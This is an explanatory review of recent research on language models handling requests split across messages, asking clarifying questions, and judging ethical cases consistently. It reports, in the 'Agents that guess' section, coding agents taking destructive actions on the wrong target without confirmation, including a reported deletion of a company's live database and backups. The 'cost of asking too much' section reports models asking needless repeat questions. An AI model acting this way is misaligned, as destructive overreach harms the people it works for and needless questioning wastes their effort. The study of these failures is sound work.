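At the fourth turn, the model hasn't been told that the snowballs melt, so the entropy argument applies. By the last turn, it has every shard. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so the shards contain nearly everything a model needs, and missing information can't explain why models still fail at the end.

A small part of the drop may come from the rules of the test. If a model replies to the last shard with another question, the conversation ends and the model gets no credit for the answer it might have given. But this can't explain the wrong answers, and on most tasks models tended to answer too soon.

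The drop also disappears when early answers need no revision. Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o a German document to translate, two sentences at a time. It scored 40.9 this way and 35.9 when it got the whole document at once. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole calculation.

In another experiment, the user sent one more message after the last shard, saying that the model's earlier answers were wrong and restating every shard in a list. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but this was still 14 points below the 90.9 it scored when given the same list without the earlier conversation.

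Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of a model's own replies more directly. In finished SHARDED conversations, they kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%), but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The average gain over all six tasks was therefore only 2.7 points.

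The effect depended heavily on the task. Scores for calling tools rose by 22 points, while scores for writing code fell by 13, perhaps because the deleted replies included useful drafts. Some failures may also have become successes by luck, since a second try sometimes works by itself. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 selected conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, and found that replacing the old replies raised the score by 36 points more than regenerating only the last reply did.

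They also replaced one reply at a time. In 48.4% of the failed pass-or-fail conversations they selected, changing a single reply turned failure into success in at least one of the positions they tried. Each conversation had about six positions, so some successes could have occurred by chance, but comparison with a control using unedited replies again showed an average gain of 8 points. A model's earlier replies therefore cause a good part of the problem, but deleting them all is too crude a solution.

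### Do larger and newer models lose less?

In the original study, larger models kept only a slightly larger share of their FULL scores, which suggests that scaling is not removing the problem. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters kept 62.5%, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion kept 64.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%. The SHARDED scores did rise, from an average of about 25 across the six tasks for the smaller Llama to about 42 for the larger one, though the two come from different releases and so differ in more than size.

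Liu and colleagues, who made the entropy argument, see this steady share as evidence that the problem doesn't depend on model size. They describe it as a relative degradation of about 60%, but that appears to be a slip, since models kept about 60% and lost about 40%. If the share were fixed, it would be a ceiling, because a model with perfect FULL scores would still score only about 61 when the request came in pieces.

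In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on newer models and found an average drop of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. The improvement from the original 39% may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new drop as relative to CONCAT, while the original was relative to FULL. Measured against CONCAT, the older models lost roughly 36%.

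Li and colleagues published the newest scores in September 2026. The gap between FULL and SHARDED was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These gaps aren't comparable with those in the original study, where GPT-4o's was about 28 points, because Li and colleagues scored only the last reply and ran the models at the lowest temperature. Within their own experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o. That is progress, but we can't tell from these scores whether it came from scale or better post-training.

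A model's score on complete requests is a poor guide to how well it handles requests that arrive in pieces. Grok 4.5 had the highest FULL score in that experiment but not the smallest gap. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same with questions that require several facts to answer. Llama-3.3-70B beat a model from Google's Gemma family by 5.1 points on whole questions but was level with it when the questions came in pieces. Letting models look up documents raised their scores but didn't remove the gap.

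Speech systems vary even more. In *SCB* (2026), a version of the test for these systems, four commercial systems scored between 5 and 25 points lower in SHARDED than in CONCAT. Another system, LEGO, scored 77.5% in all three conditions, so a drop isn't inevitable, at least on that test.

### Rewriting the conversation

Liu and colleagues tried to fix the problem without retraining anything. They put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant answers without seeing the conversation. In the snowball problem, the mediator would combine the rate, the target and the melting into one question, and leave out the answer of 3 hours.

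The mediator follows a short list of rules written by another model. That model compares failed conversations with successful one-message versions of the same tasks and writes down what the successful ones have in common. Five examples per task were enough to produce the rules.

Liu and colleagues tested three models on the four pass-or-fail tasks. They also put the shards into a logical order to rule out a confusing sequence as the cause of the drop.

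| Model | FULL | SHARDED | SHARDED with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 in FULL, but its four scores of 83.2, 96.3, 90.2 and 94.5 average 91.1.)

In SHARDED, GPT-5.2 kept only 53% of its FULL score and did worse than GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model. DeepSeek's reasoning model lost over a third of its FULL score. The Decoder reported smaller losses for recent models. The choice of tasks probably contributes to the difference, since the four here leave out captions and summaries.

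The mediator recovered around 60% of the lost points for all three models. The assistant's parameters didn't change, so the assistant must already have been able to solve many of the tasks it had been failing.

Liu and colleagues believe the mediator works because it learns how a particular user expresses things. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because the benchmark has no individual users with their own habits. One of the rules they print for the mediator is to collect the facts the user gave while "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples". That would help with any user, and it fits the evidence that a model's own earlier replies cause much of the drop in performance.

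Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system, Mem0, to retrieve facts from earlier turns, but this raised its average score only from 53.6 to 56.5. Using a plain summary of the conversation instead raised it to 54.7. People can do the mediator's job themselves. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new chat.

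### Training a model to wait

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) changed the model instead of the conversation. They noticed that a model that fails at a problem split across several messages can usually solve it from a single message, so they used its single-message behaviour to train it for conversations, in two stages.

The first stage teaches the model to wait for missing facts before it answers. Chen and colleagues split maths problems that were not in the test into shards, and set a target reply for every turn. Early targets are general, such as an invitation to say more, and later ones ask for a specific missing fact. At the last turn, the target is a full solution, which the model itself wrote when it saw all the shards in one message. The model then learns to imitate these replies, as GPT-3 learned from the contractors' answers.

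After this stage, models tend to defer too much. They have also been trained only on conversations that someone else prepared, not on ones that contain their own replies.

The second stage deals with this through self-distillation. Distillation normally trains a weaker model, the student, to match the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Here both come from the same model. The teacher is the original version and is given every shard in one message, while the student is the version in training and is given the conversation, including the replies it has just written. The teacher writes a solution, and at each token of that solution, training brings the student's probabilities for every possible next token closer to the teacher's.

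The measure of their difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the teacher's distribution, q is the student's and m is the average of the two, it is

D = ½ Σ p · log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q · log₂(q/m)

The divergence is zero when teacher and student agree completely. Suppose the next token in the snowball solution is the number of hours. The teacher gives "5" a probability of 90% and "3" a probability of 10%, while the student, with its old answer still in the conversation, gives them 30% and 70%. The averages are 60% and 40%, and the divergence is about 0.30 bits. Training lowers the divergence by making the student more likely to write "5" and less likely to write "3". Because the student gets this signal at every token, it learns much more from each conversation than it would if it were only marked right or wrong at the end.

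Chen and colleagues trained five models this way and tested them on the maths problems from the original benchmark:

| Model | CONCAT, before training | SHARDED, before | SHARDED, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

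After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of what they had scored from a single message. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the first stage alone raised the score from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding the second stage, self-distillation, raised it to 60.0 with prepared replies in the conversation and to 71.7 with the model's own replies. Ordinary distillation, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama teaching the 3-billion one, lowered the smaller model's score from 39.2 to 30.7.

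The training lowered the smallest model's CONCAT score by 7.6 points. The four larger models' scores on complete requests changed by at most 4.4 points. Most of the trained models also used fewer words, because they had stopped writing long solutions based on guesses.

What the models had learned carried over to other tasks. After training on at most 201 more examples to learn the answer format, Phi-4 improved from 38.5 to 82.2 on database queries and from 29.9 to 89.0 on tool calling. Part of the tool-calling gain came from correct formatting, because the checker had been rejecting some answers that were correct in substance.

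### What this means for a ceiling

These results show that language models can handle a request that arrives in pieces. They are also strong evidence against a fixed share of about 61%, because models with at most 14 billion parameters far exceeded it. On the maths problems, the trained Phi-4 outscored all 15 models in the original study, the best of which, GPT-4.1, scored 70.7. The two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable, because the untrained Phi-4 scored almost nine points higher in the newer experiment than in the older one.

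The claim that training aims at the wrong target fits the evidence much better. Chen and colleagues raised models' scores sharply by changing their training while keeping each model's size fixed. They attribute the problem to ordinary post-training, which rewards each reply on its own and so favours a complete answer now over a question that would lead to a better answer later. That would also explain why models of very different sizes lost similar shares of their performance, since their developers trained them in similar ways. Critics who say that scale alone won't solve the problem can point to GPT-5.2 for support. But the remedy was a modest amount of extra training on an existing model, so their claim gives little reason to expect the problem to last.

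The training has so far been tested only with an easy kind of simulated user, one who has a fixed goal from the start and eventually supplies every fact. In a preliminary check, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did about equally well when the user first gave a false number and later corrected it, but Chen and colleagues did not test users who change their minds about what they want. The test set was also small, at about 100 problems. Clarification benchmarks address the separate matter of whether a model asks the right question when the user isn't going to volunteer the answer.

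Chen and colleagues didn't train a frontier model either. The method needs access to a model's parameters, so only the developers of closed models can try it on them. In principle it should work well on these models, because a stronger model is a better teacher of itself, but very capable models may also fail for reasons that don't appear in small ones. Tests of ordinary follow-up requests can't settle this. In *ToolTurns* (2026), for example, Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, but the follow-ups were new requests rather than missing pieces of the first, and the grader couldn't see some of the evidence from earlier turns. Developers may already be training their models to wait for missing details, which could explain GPT-5.6 Luna's smaller gap. The gap could also be smaller because a larger model is better at revising its own answers, and the published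 scores don't show which explanation is right.

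## Do models ask when a request is unclear?

In the tests where a request arrived in pieces, the simulated user eventually supplied every detail. Real users often don't, so an assistant sometimes has to ask. To do this well, it must notice that the request is ambiguous, judge whether a question is worth the user's time, and choose a question whose answer matters. A model can have one of these skills and lack the others. Given "make this shorter for Maria", it might notice that there are two Marias but pick one without asking, or it might ask about something that doesn't affect the edit, such as which font she prefers.

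### Noticing without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested the first two skills on the same questions. They drew 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. In one setting, ten models answered the questions, and another model recorded whether each response contained a clarifying question. In the other, the same ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. These are the results for six of them, in percent:

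| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |

GPT-4.1 labelled three quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked about almost none of them, partly because the prompt instructed models to answer. It also labelled half of the clear questions as ambiguous, so it did not reliably distinguish the two. Its "ambiguous" labels were right 66% of the time, compared with 57.5% if it had labelled every question ambiguous. If it had asked for clarification each time it used that label, about a third of its clarifying questions would have been unnecessary.

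Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but led them to ask clarifying questions even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, even though nobody can tell from an encyclopedia which Annie the user means.

A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether a question can be answered than the model's stated judgement. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question from the same dataset, a probe scored the unanswerable one higher 94% to 98% of the time on average.

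They then had four of the models ask a question whenever a probe detected missing information in a conversation. Between 74% and 88% of these questions came while something was still missing, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random moments. But the final answers were not reliably better than when the researchers left the models alone. Perfect timing would have added at most eight percentage points, so Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is mostly how models use the user's reply. In conversations, a classifier given only the user's words did as well as the probes, so the probes may have detected little more than wording.

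### How ratings can teach a model to guess

Su and Cardie blame the gap between noticing that a request is unclear and asking about it on training that rewards whatever raters find helpful, though they do not test this. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for models' trouble with requests spread over several messages. They say training rewards each reply on its own, before the benefit of asking a question can appear.

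Suppose 70% of people who send the message about Maria mean the director. A rater gives 10 points for the right summary, 2 for the wrong one and 5 for a question, since a question leaves the user without a summary. Guessing the director earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points on average, compared with 5 for asking, so training favours guessing. If the rater instead scored the whole conversation, asking would earn 9 points, which is 10 for the right summary it leads to minus 1 for the inconvenience, and training would favour asking. The bias towards guessing is even stronger if the rater doesn't know which Maria the user meant, because a polished summary for the wrong one looks just as good.

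More training on ratings that favor guessing over asking would make a model guess more consistently. But RLHF doesn't have to reward guessing, because developers can tell raters to score good clarifying questions highly.

### Rewarding how the conversation turns out

The obvious remedy is to let a simulated user answer the model's questions, run the conversation to its end and reward the result. If the model asked several questions, though, a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) therefore adds a reward for each question:

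gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

Both probabilities come from a fixed reference model. If learning that Maria is the trainee triples the probability of the right summary, the question scores log 3. A question about fonts scores roughly zero because its answer barely changes that probability.

Users also lose patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards one version of an assistant for what it has learned about the user's intent after a fixed number of answers. Another version must allow for a user who may stop answering at any time, which should teach it to ask the most valuable questions first.

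On long tasks, rewarding the outcome becomes expensive. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete software bug reports before a coding agent starts work. They rejected task success as the reward because scoring each set of questions would mean running the coding agent on the whole task. Instead, they rewarded four qualities that should lead to success:

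- The report doesn't already answer the question.
- The question is specific to this report and doesn't duplicate another.
- The user can answer it.
- It concerns information that matters for solving the task.

To estimate what matters, they removed different details from reports and measured how often the agent still succeeded. Error messages seemed to matter most. They then tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user:

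| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the success lost to the missing details. It solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, but with 41% fewer questions. Most of the improvement came from the rewards. The same model solved only 24.2% of tasks when it was trained just to imitate example questions, and 24.4% when Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for questions that users can answer.

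Training models with rewards doesn't always work better than training them to imitate examples. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out what an ambiguous reference in a dialogue meant. When two questions were needed, a model trained with a reinforcement learning method called ArCHer asked the right number 64.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for one trained to imitate examples. When three were needed, the figures were 34.2% and 66.7%.

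### Agents that guess

A wrong guess does more harm when the model is an agent that takes dozens more steps after it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran 300 sessions in TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace. They removed information from every request and gave the agents a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", though 52% is not obviously too often when every request lacked information. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions, 3% compared with 11%.

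When the agents did ask, their first question came about halfway through the task on average. To measure the effect of such delays, Gulati and colleagues disabled the asking tool and supplied the missing information at fixed points. On short tasks using software tools, they counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal was unclear, this was 78% if the explanation came a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths, and 40% if it never came. Timing mattered less when input data was missing, with success at 46% if the clarification came at a tenth, 36% at the halfway point, and 33% if it never came.

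In the paper's code repair results, agents with an unclear goal succeeded 71% of the time when they received clarification nine tenths of the way through, and 46% when they never received it. This contradicts the abstract's claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied potentially destructive mistakes. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 tasks that involve maintaining live software, such as deleting an old branch of code. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and harness, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. The agents could act without asking for confirmation.

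Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than they should have in 56% to 68% of the runs where they acted, depending on the combination. The abstract gives this range as if it covered all runs, but the correct range for all runs is 27% to 46%. Among runs with an action, 67.9% were safe when the instruction identified the target exactly, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). By the value-of-asking rule, a sensible agent would have held back more often when the damage would spread. Ji and colleagues cite a real case from 2026 in which an agent working on a test version of a company's systems reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

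### The software around the model

How often a model asks depends partly on its harness. In UnderspecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 10.5% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex makes asking an obvious option. The rate also varies by model. Inside OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38.3%.

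*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on 48 tasks, with the goal, context or rules of each task made vague or left out. Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Largely because of NullClaw, average rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. A low rate in a single harness is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do.

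Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assuming that an agent that asked would do as well as it did with complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing rules and broke a rule every time. They seldom asked about these rules, perhaps because an agent can finish the work without noticing that a rule is missing, whereas an unclear goal stops it.

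### When the prompt tells the model to ask

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) mainly tests whether an agent asks the right questions, rather than whether it decides to ask, because the prompt requires it to clarify critical details before writing any code. The 100 tasks come from freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent can ask any number of questions of a simulated client that has the full requirements.

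Each agent then continues as two separate copies. One answers questions about what the client wants, and its answers determine the clarification score. The other builds the software, and the implementation score is the percentage of tasks on which that software passes every test.

| Model | Clarification score | Implementation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3 | 60 |
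| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0 | 63 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1 | 57 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9 | 49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8 | 49 |

GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage, because Li and colleagues used it to help write the tasks and questions. With only 100 tasks, the gaps between the top three implementation scores are also well within the margin of error.

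GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of tasks when it couldn't ask the client anything, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Its questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between 6% and 75%. Most of the remaining gap probably came from questions it didn't ask, since the nine models misstated a requirement only 3% to 6% of the time once the client had fully explained it.

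### Does scale help?

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison by model size. In its 6,120 short conversations, a simulated user replies to a clarifying question in one of six ways: precisely, vaguely, off topic, with a contradiction, with a factual error, or by refusing to say more. The model should answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after the other four. Llama-3.1 chose correctly 71.2% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 77.1% with 70 billion. Qwen-2.5 improved from 57.9% with 7 billion to 74.7% with 72 billion.

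An assistant that always asked again would score about 67%, so these averages overstate the ability of models that ask a lot. Qwen's gain is still real. The larger model was right 74% of the time after the four unhelpful kinds of reply, compared with 45% for the smaller one, and was nearly as good as the smaller one at answering after a precise reply.

However, both larger models were worse at accepting a refusal. Qwen's score on this fell from 72.9% for the smaller model to 59.8% for the larger one. Reasoning models also scored lower than their developers' ordinary models. OpenAI's o3 scored 64.2% and its GPT-4.1 scored 72.1%, while DeepSeek's R1 scored 68.6% and its V3 scored 72.1%.

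Luo and colleagues got more from a better procedure than from a larger model. They had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen list what was missing and guess the type of user before deciding whether to ask. This raised its score to 88.0%, above all ten models they had tested without the procedure. However, the procedure included the benchmark's own list of user types, which helped.

On Su and Cardie's test, newer models were better at noticing ambiguity but no more likely to ask about it. GPT-3.5 Turbo called ambiguous questions ambiguous 5 percentage points more often than it did clear ones. This difference grew to 9 points for GPT-4, 18 for GPT-4o and 24 for GPT-4.1, yet none of the four asked for clarification on more than 0.5% of the ambiguous questions. One would expect this pattern if training rewarded the wrong thing.

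When the prompt tells models to ask for clarification, newer ones do better. In SWE-Clar, GPT-6 Astra's clarification score is 9.4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, well outside the margin of error. But newer or more expensive models don't always do better. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek's Flash model succeeded on 24.8% of underspecified runs and its Pro model on 19.5%, although a five-minute time limit may have hurt the slower model.

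None of the comparisons between model generations keeps the training method fixed, so they can't show how much of the progress came from scale, but they do make a plateau in question quality look unlikely. CLARITI matched GPT-5 with only 8 billion parameters, so better-targeted training can substitute for a good deal of scale, at least for questions about bug reports.

### The cost of asking too much

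Models can ask too many questions once developers reward them for asking. In ClarifyMT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered after only 36.8% of precise replies from users. In the remaining cases, it asked another question even though the user had just given it the information it needed.

Extra questions don't necessarily improve the result either. Vijayvargiya and colleagues looked at how many questions GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano asked about each bug report. As the number rose, the agent's success levelled off and the share of questions that a user could answer fell. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, one policy that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a policy that never asked, so the questions took the user effort to answer without improving accuracy.

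People also stop paying attention to frequent interruptions. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. Someone who approves nearly everything may not notice a request that would delete the wrong database.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

Sometimes the user doesn't know enough to answer a clarifying question. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through, so the module would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this and would say yes if the agent asked whether to add the module. An agent that treats the instruction as evidence of the owner's goal,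 to charge each customer once, would read the logs and find the problem.

Unclear requests seem to be common. In 100 real sessions with coding agents, 56% of the opening instructions left out something that turned out to be necessary. Users later added useful requirements, 52% of which the agents could have inferred from the project itself.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind in software and research. Each has five requirements, and the opening instruction covers at most two of them. The agent can work out the others from files, records or experiments. The eight frontier models in the study completed 61% to 83% of tasks at the first attempt when every requirement was written down, but only 3% to 28% when given just the opening instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. MiMo-v2.6-Pro, which did best with the opening instruction alone, fell from 81.3% to 28.1%.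 The study included no Claude or GPT-6 model.

The prompt accounted for part of the problem. Models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when told to treat the instruction as evidence than when told to take it literally. Three of the models completed no more tasks when they wrote a plan first. In an audit of 100 failures, 72 came from mishandling evidence. In 21 of them, the agent's own test had printed the violation and the agent changed nothing in response.

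Inferring what the user wants can look like guessing because both draw on context, but they differ in whether the evidence supports only one answer. Human reviewers checked that the files and records in Liu and colleagues' tasks pointed to a single right behaviour, while a vague instruction in UnderspecBench fitted several targets equally well, and agents picked a plausible one and acted on the wrong target. An agent can usually tell which case it faces by reading before it changes anything, which takes none of the user's time. If several targets still fit and a mistake would be hard to undo, it should ask.

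## Does a model judge the same ethical case the same way each time?

A model can understand exactly what a user is asking and still give different advice when asked again. Suppose a man knows that his friend's fiancé has gambling debts, and he asks an assistant what to do. On Monday it urges him to tell her, and on Tuesday, given the same facts, it urges him to keep the secret. At least one of those answers is bad advice. Researchers test for this by changing something about a case, asking again and counting how often the verdict flips. A flip is a fault only if the change to the case made no moral difference, and some of the best-known tests include changes that do make a moral difference.

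### One dilemma in seven versions

Say a model advises the man to break his promise and tell his friend before the couple sign the mortgage on Friday. Whether it would be wrong to advise silence in another version depends on the version:

| What changes | New version | Is a flip a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | He sends the same message again | Yes, but a minor one if the model had called it a close case |
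| The wording | The fiancé "owes money to bookmakers" | Yes |
| The order of the options | "Should I keep quiet or tell her?" | Yes |
| The form of the question | "Should I keep quiet?" | Yes |
| The narrator | The fiancé tells the story | Sometimes |
| The moral question | "Would telling her break a promise?" | No, because this is a different question |
| A relevant fact | The couple won't sign anything for a year | No |

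In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) argue that two incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct, and that if we can't tell which is right, we have little reason to trust either. They make an exception for people who change their minds for a reason. That exception doesn't cover a model that starts from a fresh context, because it has learned nothing since its last answer.

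Models usually pick each token partly at random, so some changes in a model's verdict are due to chance. If a model recommends telling her with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 90% and 50% when p is 50%. An even split may fairly reflect how the reasons balance, but then each answer should present the case as close. If half the answers are "you must tell her" and the other half are "you must not", everyone who asks only once is misled about how close the case is.

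The form of the question also matters. A model contradicts itself if it answers "yes" to both "must I tell her?" and "must I keep quiet?", but it can consistently answer "no" to both, since the man may be free to do either.

A new narrator often brings new information. The fiancé might mention that he has stopped gambling and is repaying the money. Even if he adds nothing, he can confess to her himself, an option the man lacks. But if a model, given exactly the same facts, tells the man that he would be right to speak up and tells the fiancé that the man would be wrong to, it is just siding with whoever is asking.

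A model that always gives the same answer would pass any test of sameness, so a good test also includes changes that should affect the answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) paraphrases each of its medical dilemmas and also reverses the values at stake, so that a patient who preferred treatment A now prefers treatment B.

### Repeating and rewording a case

Recent models rarely change their judgment when only the wording changes. The paraphrases of those medical dilemmas replaced 20% to 100% of the words in a key phrase. At every level of rewording, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their judgment on average in fewer than 9% of trials. This was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% rate when the case was repeated unchanged.

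Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, ran 100 scenarios three times on each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In any one setting, a model's yes-or-no verdict varied between runs on at most 7 of the 100. Every model also gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Madur had expected more flips. Ten pairs are too few to establish a rate, though, because a model that flipped on one pair in five would still have an 11% chance of giving matching verdicts on all ten.

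*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 prompts, one of which asks whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first. Paraphrasing produced no reliable change in how often the four models put the dog first. Individual answers could still have changed, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who is to blame. A separate model wrote eleven altered versions of each post. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. They made 129,156 judgments of altered posts. The study counted a judgment as a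 flip if it differed from the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

Surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. To measure noise, van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted how often a model's three verdicts on the original post were not all the same. The rate ranged from 3.9% of posts for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. They conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely noise.

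That comparison is too generous to the models, because three runs give chance more opportunities to produce a disagreement than one run does. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and a model gives its usual one 95% of the time. Its three verdicts will fail to match in

1 − 0.95³ − 0.05³ = 14%

of cases, but a single new verdict will differ from the majority of the three only about 6% of the time. By the same reasoning, noise alone should flip fewer than 3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, and surface edits flipped 7.3%. So trivial edits probably do have a small real effect, at least on that model.

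A few of the edits may not have been trivial. One removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a dispute about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

### Changing who tells the story

Changes of viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts in the same experiment, over three times the rate for surface edits. These changes were retellings in the third person, which flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and in the first person, which flipped 21.3%. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person retellings kept the same narrator and mainly removed the forum's vocabulary, for example by replacing "AITA" with "Am I at fault?". The results therefore don't quite support the conclusion that models judge a conflict differently depending on who describes it.

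Most of the effect may therefore come from the forum's language. More than half of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and both rewrites shifted verdicts towards blaming everyone or no one. Perhaps the forum's vocabulary leads models to imitate its users, who usually side with the person posting. If so, these flips are faults, because the vocabulary has no bearing on who is to blame. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the viewpoint can subtly alter how intentional an act seems, which is morally relevant.

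In one post, a man's girlfriend, who often becomes very anxious after caffeine, asks him for a cup of Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and tries to change her mind, and she is hurt. The post ends with him asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him, and Claude described him as "overstepping boundaries".

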